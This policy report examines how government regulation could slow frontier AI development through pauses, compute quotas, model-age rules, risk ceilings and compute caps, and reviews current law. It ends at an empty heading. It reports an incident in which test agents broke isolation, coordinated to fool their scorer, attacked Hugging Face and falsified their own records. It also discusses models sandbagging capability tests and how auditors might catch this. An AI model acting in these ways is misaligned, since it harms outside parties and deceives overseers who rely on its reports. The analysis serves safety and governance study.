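# Slowing AI Progress by Government Regulation: Design, Economic Cost and Political Feasibility

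## What slowing AI by law would mean

Slowing AI by law means using government power to limit how fast companies improve their most capable AI systems. These systems are called frontier models, and they are at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who want such a law mostly fear that capability is rising faster than anyone can make the systems safe or adapt institutions to them. Regulators usually deal with products that already exist, but here they would have to slow the arrival of better ones.

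### What makes AI improve

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, three inputs drive AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train a model (build it by having it learn from examples) and then run it for customers. Algorithms are the training methods, and better ones produce a more capable model with the same compute. Data is the text, images and artificially generated material the model learns from.

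Compute has grown fastest. *Trends in AI*, a running set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

Estimates differ on how much AI progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while methods common to the whole industry made that compute only 7.5 times as effective. An earlier analysis, described in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), gave algorithms a larger role, with efficiency rising more than 10,000-fold over ten years while compute grew ten-million-fold. The estimates may differ partly because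 of how progress is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some improvements pay off only at large scale, so the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute.

Compute is a convenient target for legislators because it is physical and countable, and limiting it would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a company with clever methods and few chips could still make substantial progress under a limit.

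### AI that builds AI

AI models now do part of the research that improves them. This research, called AI R&D, covers writing code, running experiments and deciding which ideas to try. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) did 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday. By November the ratio was 5.7.

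These figures measure activity, which is a poor guide to progress. OpenAI expects research to speed up less than its usage numbers imply, because the tasks that agents do badly become the bottleneck. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research and produce the next model sooner. At present, the share of the work that humans still do limits the speed of this loop. If AI does 90% of a job instantly, the whole job goes ten times faster, because people still need as long as before to do the other 10%. If AI does 99%, the job goes a hundred times faster. (Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.) The last steps of automation could therefore speed up research far more than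 the first ones, unless a shortage of compute for experiments becomes the new limit.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating its own software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimates that takeoff would last a year and a half at full speed, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses that estimate to model how regulation might work. Congress can take several years to act, so takeoff could be over before it passes a law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older scale, which would call a takeoff of that length "moderate" and reserves "fast" for minutes to days. On when takeoff might happen, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems,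 projected from simple trends that AI would do over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

Evidence on whether the loop has begun to speed up AI progress was mixed when IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) reviewed it in August 2026. Anthropic's benchmarks showed its newest models improving at a faster rate, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent change. IFP also thought full automation might only sustain the existing trend. A later METR estimate, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, probably with help from the company's internal AI. This newer evidence favours some acceleration, though it covers only the kind of task that is easiest to measure.

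*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a more general doubt about how much superior intelligence would speed up discovery. If the remaining discoveries are easy, superior intelligence adds little, a factor of 1.8 in the paper's model. If they are hard, AI has to test many hypotheses in the physical world, which takes time. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would remake medicine or industry within weeks. It applies less to AI R&D, where most experiments run on computers.

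### Three different aims

People who talk about slowing AI may want takeoff to start later, takeoff to last longer, or superintelligence never to be built. A pause is a temporary halt to improving frontier models. It delays takeoff if a government orders it before takeoff begins, and lengthens takeoff if it comes partway through. Pacing means slowing the rate at which frontier models improve without stopping it. Pacing during takeoff makes takeoff last longer, and pacing that begins early enough also delays the start. A superintelligence ban is meant to achieve the third aim through a lasting prohibition on building AI that exceeds humans across domains.

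Suppose, purely for illustration, that takeoff would begin in January 2028 and last 18 months at full speed.

| Policy | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2028 | July 2029 | 18 months |
| 18-month pause just before takeoff | July 2029 | January 2031 | 18 months |
| Pacing at half speed during takeoff | January 2028 | January 2031 | 36 months |
| Superintelligence ban | January 2028 | Not while the ban holds | Open |

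The pause and the half-speed rule reach the end of takeoff in the same month. Half speed gives researchers three years with models already in takeoff, whereas the pause gives them 18 extra months with weaker ones. That difference could matter because weaker models may teach researchers less about the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the risks of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (Amodei, 2026).

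However, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assigns a risk to each month that a model of a given capability is in use, so a longer takeoff adds exposure if it means more time at dangerous capability levels, even as safety research lowers the monthly risk. Companies also keep accumulating chips during a pause, which could make takeoff faster than the table assumes.

Public debate mixes up the aims. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as delaying superintelligence to 2040, and Semafor described it as a temporary pause on which the United States and China would cooperate. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, described it as roughly a decade of slower development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology,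 asked for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last only "until there is broad scientific consensus" on its safety and strong public support (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). IFP calls the term "pacing" vague. Its own version would shift resources away from the riskiest automated R&D, but capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

### The reasons for slowing, and the objections

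In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident at OpenAI in July.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software through flaws they are given. It meant each agent to work in isolation, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the program that scored the test. Some 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently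 to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the finer numbers are approximate. The broad account is solid enough. Containment failed at a leading company, and agents went well beyond the limits of their assignment in pursuit of a test score. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei grants. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same dispositions could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he offers no calculation for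 that forecast.

Researchers doubt that security controls alone will prevent more incidents like OpenAI's as agents grow more capable, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports. Pachocki adds that reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, one of the main ways of checking on it, is becoming less reliable. He concludes that no company has solved alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) or monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

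Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes a premise of the case for a slowdown, that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the paper is right, a slowdown gives up benefits for very little, and IFP expects that those benefits could include faster economic growth and cures for diseases. Pachocki wants companies to slow down but sees a strong argument against it, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop hostile agents. That argument is weaker if every developer slows down, because attackers' models then improve more slowly too, but if some developers don't, defenders fall behind.

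According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that China does not intend to slow down, and that its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by accusing US organisations of fearmongering. Amodei's safety proposals have also met suspicion in the United States, where *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, likens them to drug companies designing approval rules so onerous that no generic drug could reach the market. Careful drafting might address that objection, but it would not determine what Chinese companies do.

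### Why the argument turns to government

Two companies that would both prefer a slower race will still carry on, because each does best if only the other slows and worst if it slows alone. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it explains why pleas to the industry have achieved little. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recalls that no company paused when an open letter asked all of them to in 2023. Anthropic has said that pausing alone would only change who leads.

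The companies could promise one another to slow down, but in the United States that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work would also prove in court that an agreement existed. The companies could not count on safety as a defence either. When a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition was dangerous, the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

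A court might be more lenient toward an agreement between companies to slow frontier AI, since the possible harms are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. But few company lawyers would want to take that chance when losing could mean triple damages. A statute would largely remove the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a binding legal duty is not conspiring with its rivals. It would also change the incentives, since each company would know that its domestic competitors face the same limit.

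Governments may not always be able to slow AI by law. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI development could move beyond a government's reach if chips spread to more countries, if methods of training a model across scattered sites improve, or if AI R&D is automated. It concedes that nobody knows how far hardware can spread before governments lose control, so the argument supports preparing early more than it supports any particular deadline.

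### Rules on development and rules on release

Most AI law governs the release or use of models. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a strong version of such law, modelled on aviation regulation. Independent experts would test powerful models for four kinds of risk, and the government could block the release of those that failed. This may slow development indirectly, since a company that cannot sell a model has less money to develop the next one, but the company could still use the blocked model in its own laboratory.

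Takeoff depends mainly on what happens inside AI laboratories. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and the attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test that involved an unreleased model. A law meant to change the pace of AI therefore has to cover training, experiments and the internal use of models.

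It also has to say which of them it restricts, which is a hard choice because computing power can shift from restricted models to others. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. An analyst asked to design or judge a law therefore has to begin with what it restricts, then identify the legal power behind it and the body that enforces it. Only then can the analyst calculate how long the law would delay AI progress, and how much of that delay would remain if development moved abroad. The next step is to estimate the economic cost, including lost output and investment in the first years and lost growth over decades, and to check whether the estimates fit the record of earlier regulated technologies. The analyst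 must then weigh the lost growth against the reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Finally, the analyst has to judge whether a legislature would pass such a law, and how much the people campaigning for it can do to bring it about, compared with voters, industry, governments and accidents.

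## Choosing what the rule restricts

A law can't directly set the speed of AI progress, so lawmakers have to restrict something that drives it, such as compute or the use of AI in research. A company may then comply while its models improve just as fast by another route. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how pacing would work, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

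The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four options: a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models for AI R&D, and a ceiling on risk. The group would move from the easiest option to the hardest, using only one of the middle two. Other proposals would cap training compute, limit research or chip supply, or require companies to submit their plans for approval.

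### Sending all compute to customers

The simplest option is a pause, which the government would enforce by allowing companies to use their compute only for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Inspectors would measure only the share of compute that serves customers. Training, experiments and companies' own use of their models would be illegal, and chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. Companies could keep selling every model they had already finished.

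A ban on all training runs is easy to apply because the purpose of a run doesn't matter. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose the ban with little setup, and sees it as a stopgap until a rule that allows training is ready.

The word "customer" leaves a loophole. A company could sell inference to a friendly firm that generates training data, sorts it and sends it back. To prevent this, the group would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customers' records. Drafters would also have to decide whether one frontier company can be another's customer. If it can, two of them could rent each other's agents for research.

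Companies could also prepare for the end of the pause. They could generate and store training data before the pause started, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run models during it. Chips would also keep accumulating, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, and this compute overhang would speed progress once the restriction ended. Inspectors might see little of this during the pause, but it would become apparent afterwards if the first new models were much better than the old trend would predict.

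A strict version also stops safety research that needs compute, and exempting that research would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for one as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China. They disagree partly about how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, which a rule that only slows one country's companies couldn't provide.

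### Setting shares of compute

The second option lets training continue on a small share of a company's compute. A frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for AI R&D. This report calls this the example rule because the group offers the percentages as illustrations. Either minimum could slow AI by itself if it were high enough. The group combines them so that companies keep earning money and safety research grows.

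How drastic the rule is depends on how companies divide their compute now. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a company at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. The example rule would cut that company's capability research to a tenth, multiply its safety research by five and raise its customer service by a little over half, to 70% of compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate their own proposal with a company that spends 64% on capabilities and 19% on customers. Reaching 70% would require that company to provide nearly four times as much customer service, and it might not find enough buyers at a profitable price.

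Cutting research compute slows research less than proportionally. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so cutting it to a tenth leaves the pace at about a third. A company with fewer chips would presumably drop its least promising experiments first.

To check the shares, inspectors need a record of everything the company's chips do. Larsen and Dean would have each company log the user, chip type and hours for every workload, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Hours on different chips have to be converted into a common unit. Otherwise a company could meet its quota by giving customers the oldest chips and researchers the newest. A company could also leave some chips out of the log, so the AI Futures Project wants auditors who work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee, and strong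 protection for whistleblowers.

Even an honest company would escape part of the restriction over time, because the limit is a share of a growing total. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compute quadruples every year. At that rate, after about 20 months, 5% of a company's compute would equal 50% of what it had at the start. The company would then be doing at least as much research as before the rule, though still far less than it would have done without it. A fixed limit on the amount of research compute would prevent this, but it would need revising as technology changed.

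The AI Futures Project proposes measuring how capable the models are and adjusting the shares accordingly. The government could use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests so that companies can't train for them. A company might deliberately make its models do badly on such tests, which is called sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training a model further on AI R&D tasks to see what it can really do, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to fail. If scores rose much faster than the research budget could explain, auditors would have reason to look for hidden compute.

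A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal asked how it would apply to research start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence. A laboratory without products has no customers for 70% of its compute, so it would have to rent out most of its chips or close. Exempting such laboratories would avoid this, but larger companies could then move their research to them.

Another problem with the example rule is that it adds most of the extra time early, when models are weaker. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a model in which research with a given amount of compute goes ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start, because the AI doing the research is better. Suppose a rule triples the time each step takes. An early step of six months then takes 18 months, a gain of a year, while a late step of two weeks takes six weeks, a gain of four weeks. The AI Futures Project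 would rather have the extra time late, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help more with safety research.

### Publishing instead of defining safety research

A company that must use a quarter of its compute for safety has an incentive to label other work as safety. Inspectors would struggle to catch this, because the company understands its research better than they do and because much research improves both safety and the product. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably makes it safer and more useful to customers.

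The AI Futures Project avoids the question by requiring companies to publish the work they do with the share of compute set aside for safety. If a company used that compute to find a better training method, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the method for free. It would do better to use the compute for something competitors can't copy, or for safety research it wants. The inspector then has the much easier job of checking that the company published the work.

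Full publication could make the research less useful. Safety researchers need to study the systems a company really uses, and a company won't let them run experiments with its best algorithms if it has to reveal them afterwards. The group would require companies to publish all results and most of the code, but let them withhold parts that reveal, for example, a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress in capabilities was published. The safety share would start at about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to 25% once the system worked.

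Publishing capability research removes the private advantage it gives, but the discoveries still speed up everyone who reads them. To account for this, the group assumes in its modelling that the 25% of compute for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% for AI R&D would, so it treats the example rule as if it allowed 10% for AI R&D. Foreign developers could also read the publications, which is one reason the group would not want the United States to be the only country publishing all its AI research.

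In November, Larsen and Dean, two members of the group, proposed sorting the workloads after all, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. They would count anything that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and cap that category at, for instance, 15% of compute. This strict definition makes it harder to disguise capability research as safety research, but it also puts a lot of valuable safety research under the cap, where it competes with profitable research. They admit that many cases are unclear and that they aren't very confident in any given detail. Publication seems better to try first where there are few inspectors, and sorting becomes more practical once the logs exist.

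### Keeping the newest models out of research

Under the third option, companies could train and sell any model, but only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI R&D or help with it. Inspectors would check each model's age and what the company used it for.

The rule targets recursive self-improvement and leaves most other activity alone. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old assistant is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule barely slows research. During a fast takeoff, the older assistant is far worse and research slows a great deal. The delay therefore comes late, and people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to object. The AI Futures Project adds that the rule postpones the moment when models can sabotage research or shape their successors to share their goals. The public would also get new models before the company's researchers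 could use them, and so would have more time to respond.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that the end of training is hard to define. Companies train a model on large amounts of text, then train it further by rewarding good answers, and may keep updating it after release. If every update restarts the nine-month wait, a company can't fix a fault in an approved model without losing the use of it for that time. Otherwise, the company can register an early version and make it much stronger during the wait.

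Starting the clock when training begins would be worse. Epoch AI estimates that the time companies spend training frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach nine months by around 2027 if the trend continued. A model that took nine months to train would qualify on the day it was finished. A workable definition might count from the date the company freezes an exact copy of the model, with an exception for small security fixes. Inspectors could retest the copy periodically, and higher scores would mean the company had changed more than it admitted.

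The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. This worry is only partly convincing, because the company could release the new model and learn from how customers used it. But the company would learn little about how the model behaves as an AI researcher, the use that matters most here, and after nine months it could suddenly put a far more capable model to work.

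Inspectors would also have to decide which uses count as AI R&D. A programmer might ask a model to speed up code that serves customers, and the same code might run training experiments the next day. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them.

Amodei now supports a shorter version. In the passage Lifland quotes, he proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily start with a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a short wait does so little because researchers carry on with the last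 model that cleared it, which is only slightly behind. Amodei's wording could weaken the rule further, because a company that improved its models in many small steps might never produce one "significantly" better than the last.

### Setting a ceiling on risk

The first three options aim to reduce danger by restricting speed or its causes, while the fourth would restrict danger directly. A company would have to present a safety case, a documented argument, open to outside checking, that its activities stay below a stated level of risk. Several independent assessors with employee-like access would each estimate the company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

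The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests limiting each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover to about 1% a month. It assumes that the chance of such a takeover would be 75% if takeoff ran at full speed, and that the rule could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three frontier companies each had a 1% monthly risk, and the risks were independent, the combined chance would reach 40% after about 17 months, which is roughly how long takeoff would last without any slowdown. If the rule stretched takeoff to 30 months, the limit for each company would have to be below 0.6% a month to keep the combined chance at 40%.

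The group concedes that 1% is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. But the group doubts that companies could easily meet even 1% during an AI takeoff, when each training run might produce a more capable model than anyone expected.

This option is attractive because a company could go faster by becoming safer. It might choose a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people can read, or pay for other AI systems to watch its agents. If it caught a model trying to shape its successor, it would have to withdraw that model, whereas a company under the example rule could keep using it within the 5%. A good assessor would also be strictest late in takeoff. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary on the four options, favours this one even though it is harder to put into practice, and suggests that a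 minimum share for safety research could complement it.

The rule depends on risk estimates, which are subjective. Aviation regulators can count failures over many millions of flights, but there is no such record for AI takeovers. Experience wouldn't settle the matter quickly either. If three companies each had a true risk of 1% every month, there would still be a 70% chance of a full year without a catastrophe. An assessor who estimated 1% and another who estimated 0.01% could both cite that year as support.

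Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects weak standards and strong pressure to continue to lead assessors to approve dangerous work and make it look respectable. He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. The version he criticises mainly blocks the release of dangerous models. The AI Futures Project's version covers everything a company does, so its assessors could in principle consider the danger of accelerating AI progress or of thieves stealing an algorithm. They would still have to quantify that danger, and Westover's objection applies to that step too.

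The estimates might show that the system is failing. If assessors disagreed by a factor of a hundred, the average would mean very little. If every company came in just under the ceiling month after month, the assessors would probably be choosing their estimates to fit. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal would require insurance instead, so that someone with money at stake sets the price of risk. This could work for hacking and other limited damage, but no insurer could pay for the loss of human control over AI.

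### Capping training compute

Earlier rules used training compute to decide which models had to meet extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10^26. A cap would instead prohibit training any model with more compute than the limit.

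The number of operations in a training run is easy to estimate before the run starts. Multiply the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 in 100 days. Few companies can afford a run of that size, so a cap there would not affect most of the industry, and companies could sell any model trained with fewer operations.

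However, better algorithms let a company get more from the same number of operations. The estimate that algorithms became 10,000 times as efficient over ten years implies a gain of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a training run at the cap would achieve as much after two years as a run six times as large would have at the start, and after five years as much as one 100 times as large. Other estimates of the improvement are much lower, so it is hard to know how quickly to lower the cap. If regulators lowered it enough to keep up with the faster estimate, the cap would eventually restrict ordinary companies and universities. Regulators would know that the cap had become less effective when models trained below it matched older models trained above it.

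Fixed thresholds also date from a time when capability depended mainly on one very large training run. Developers now get much of their improvement from further training after that run, from data that other models generate and from letting models reason for longer. A cap on each run doesn't cover most of this unless drafters count it all together, and it doesn't cover experiments. Larsen and Dean's cap on all capability research covers more because their definition includes experiments, data generation and the agents that help researchers.

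*AI breakout time* finds a limit defined by time better than caps on single runs or on the number of chips one organisation may hold. Its rule would keep permitted AI far enough from dangerous AI that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least a set period to cross the gap. In principle this solves the erosion problem, because the limit tightens when better algorithms make the crossing faster. But someone has to forecast how long that team would take, and forecasters disagree widely about the speed of AI research.

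### Limiting research, chips or plans

A government could restrict research itself by limiting the number of researchers, banning work on certain topics or forbidding the use of AI in research. These rules would be harder to monitor than limits on compute, because compute use can be metered while researchers can develop ideas anywhere. Limits on the number of researchers would also become less effective each year as AI did more of the work.

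In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a narrower approach. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer and the others would stop training and releasing similar models and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett were less certain that developers should stop the research itself. The ban on publication conflicts with the example rule, which forces companies to publish. The example rule seems right for routine efficiency improvements, since it removes the reason to use safety compute to pursue them. But publishing a discovery that would let many people build something dangerous is a terrible idea, so an auditor would need the power to keep such a discovery secret even though it advances capabilities.

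Restricting the supply of chips is easier to enforce, because chips and data centres are hard to hide, and it prevents a compute overhang. But it acts slowly, since companies keep the chips they have, and it doesn't control how they use them. A company that now uses 50% of its compute for research and 45% to serve customers could cut the customer share to 15% and raise the research share to 80%. This would increase its research compute by 60% without any new chips. The first noticeable effects would be higher prices and longer waits for customers. IFP similarly objects that a ban on new data centres would slow AI research but also deny people the compute to solve other problems.

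Prior approval would require a company to submit its plan and wait for permission before it trained a new frontier model or used one internally. Under Amodei's latest proposal, which comes close to this, companies would assess the risks each time they started training or internal use, and the government could block either. Prior approval would let officials ask for better security before a dangerous model existed. But research plans change constantly, so a detailed plan would soon be out of date, and a vague one would permit almost anything. If the agency approved nearly everything, or if companies waited months because it had too few staff, the law would do more to create paperwork than to control risk.

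The agency would also need a standard for refusing permission, which Alaga and Schuett show is hard to write. A pause is so disruptive that the threshold should be high, but a high threshold lets some dangerous models through. They don't specify the threshold or when two models are similar enough for one to count against the other. The shift of resources that IFP favours would begin only if companies crossed thresholds set in advance for particular kinds of automated AI R&D. Agreeing on the thresholds before anyone knows which company will cross them first might make the decision less political.

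### How the restrictions compare

The table describes each restriction as its supporters would want it to work. "Abuse" means the opportunity for officials to favour or punish a particular company.

| Restriction | Ease of measurement | When the delay falls | Room for abuse by government | What the company may still sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute to customers | Fairly easy | Whenever the pause applies | Low | Models it has already finished |
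| Example rule (70% customers, 25% published safety research) | Moderate, needs full compute logs | Mostly early in takeoff | Low, higher if officials can adjust the shares | All its models, old and new |
| Only models nine months old may do AI R&D | Moderate, model dates and uses are disputable | Mostly late | Moderate | All its models, often before its own researchers can use them |
| Risk ceiling of 1% a month | Very hard | Late, if assessors judge well | High | Whatever keeps it under the ceiling |
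| Cap on training compute | Easy for one run, hard for all training | Early, then wears off | Low | Models below the cap |
| Limits on research | Very hard | Depends on the topic | High | Existing models, and new ones from permitted research |
| Limits on chip supply | Easy | Builds up over years | Moderate, through permits and allocations | All its models, but with less compute to run them |
| Prior approval of plans | Easy to check for a permit, hard to judge the plan | Whenever officials refuse or delay | High | Existing models and those from approved plans |

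The restrictions that are easiest to measure mostly don't delay AI when delay is most valuable. Restrictions that could do this rely on judgement, which can be corrupted. The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on compute applies equally to every frontier company, and that an official bribed to ignore a violation would be ignoring a number in a log. An official who pressured a risk assessor would leave no such evidence, because nobody can prove that the assessor's honest estimate would have been different. IFP adds that a regulatory system can also be misused to concentrate power in a few companies, so even a rule that sets the same percentage for every company is suspect if only the largest can afford the audits.

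The model-age rule is the main exception to this pattern, since it slows AI late in takeoff and needs only a moderate amount of judgement. It might be the best single choice if drafters could agree on when training ends. For now, the example rule has the advantage that companies can already count its central quantity. Lawmakers could improve its timing by writing into the law a schedule that shrinks the share for AI R&D as models pass agreed capability scores. This would save more of the delay for the dangerous part of takeoff without leaving each cut to an official's discretion, but it would give companies a much stronger reason to make their models fail the tests.

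## Giving the rule legal force and an enforcer

No law in force in December 2026 limits how fast a company may improve its models. Existing laws mostly make companies disclose risks and report accidents, so a restriction on AI R&D would need new legal authority and inspectors to check that companies comply. In the United States, the president could try to issue an order under emergency powers, which would be quick but legally weak. A statute passed by Congress would be much stronger but might not pass until after takeoff.

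### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries could give officials an early view of automated research, but a company that reports a danger accurately can continue the work. The state can fine a company for breaking its plan, which the company writes itself.

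New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California also has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, and its governor ordered officials in September to implement it faster, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and the other modest measures Anthropic had supported "are not enough".

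The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Companies whose models pose systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce its risks, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Forkast reports that the Commission has used Article 91 to request information from more than 30 AI companies. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company in California could therefore automate its AI R&D with a model it never sells in Europe, and the Commission would have little power to stop it.

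The White House Accord on Super Intelligence isn't a law at all. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as use, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
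2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits speed. A company could satisfy all four while doubling its research compute, and it chooses its own auditor. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies. One of OpenAI's controls had failed to keep its agents off the internet before the attack on Hugging Face. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes. The agreement does mention that its steps might later become law, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns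 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". If Congress wrote the four layers into law, companies would have to be audited, but the auditors would still have no speed limit to check.

### Acting under existing statutes

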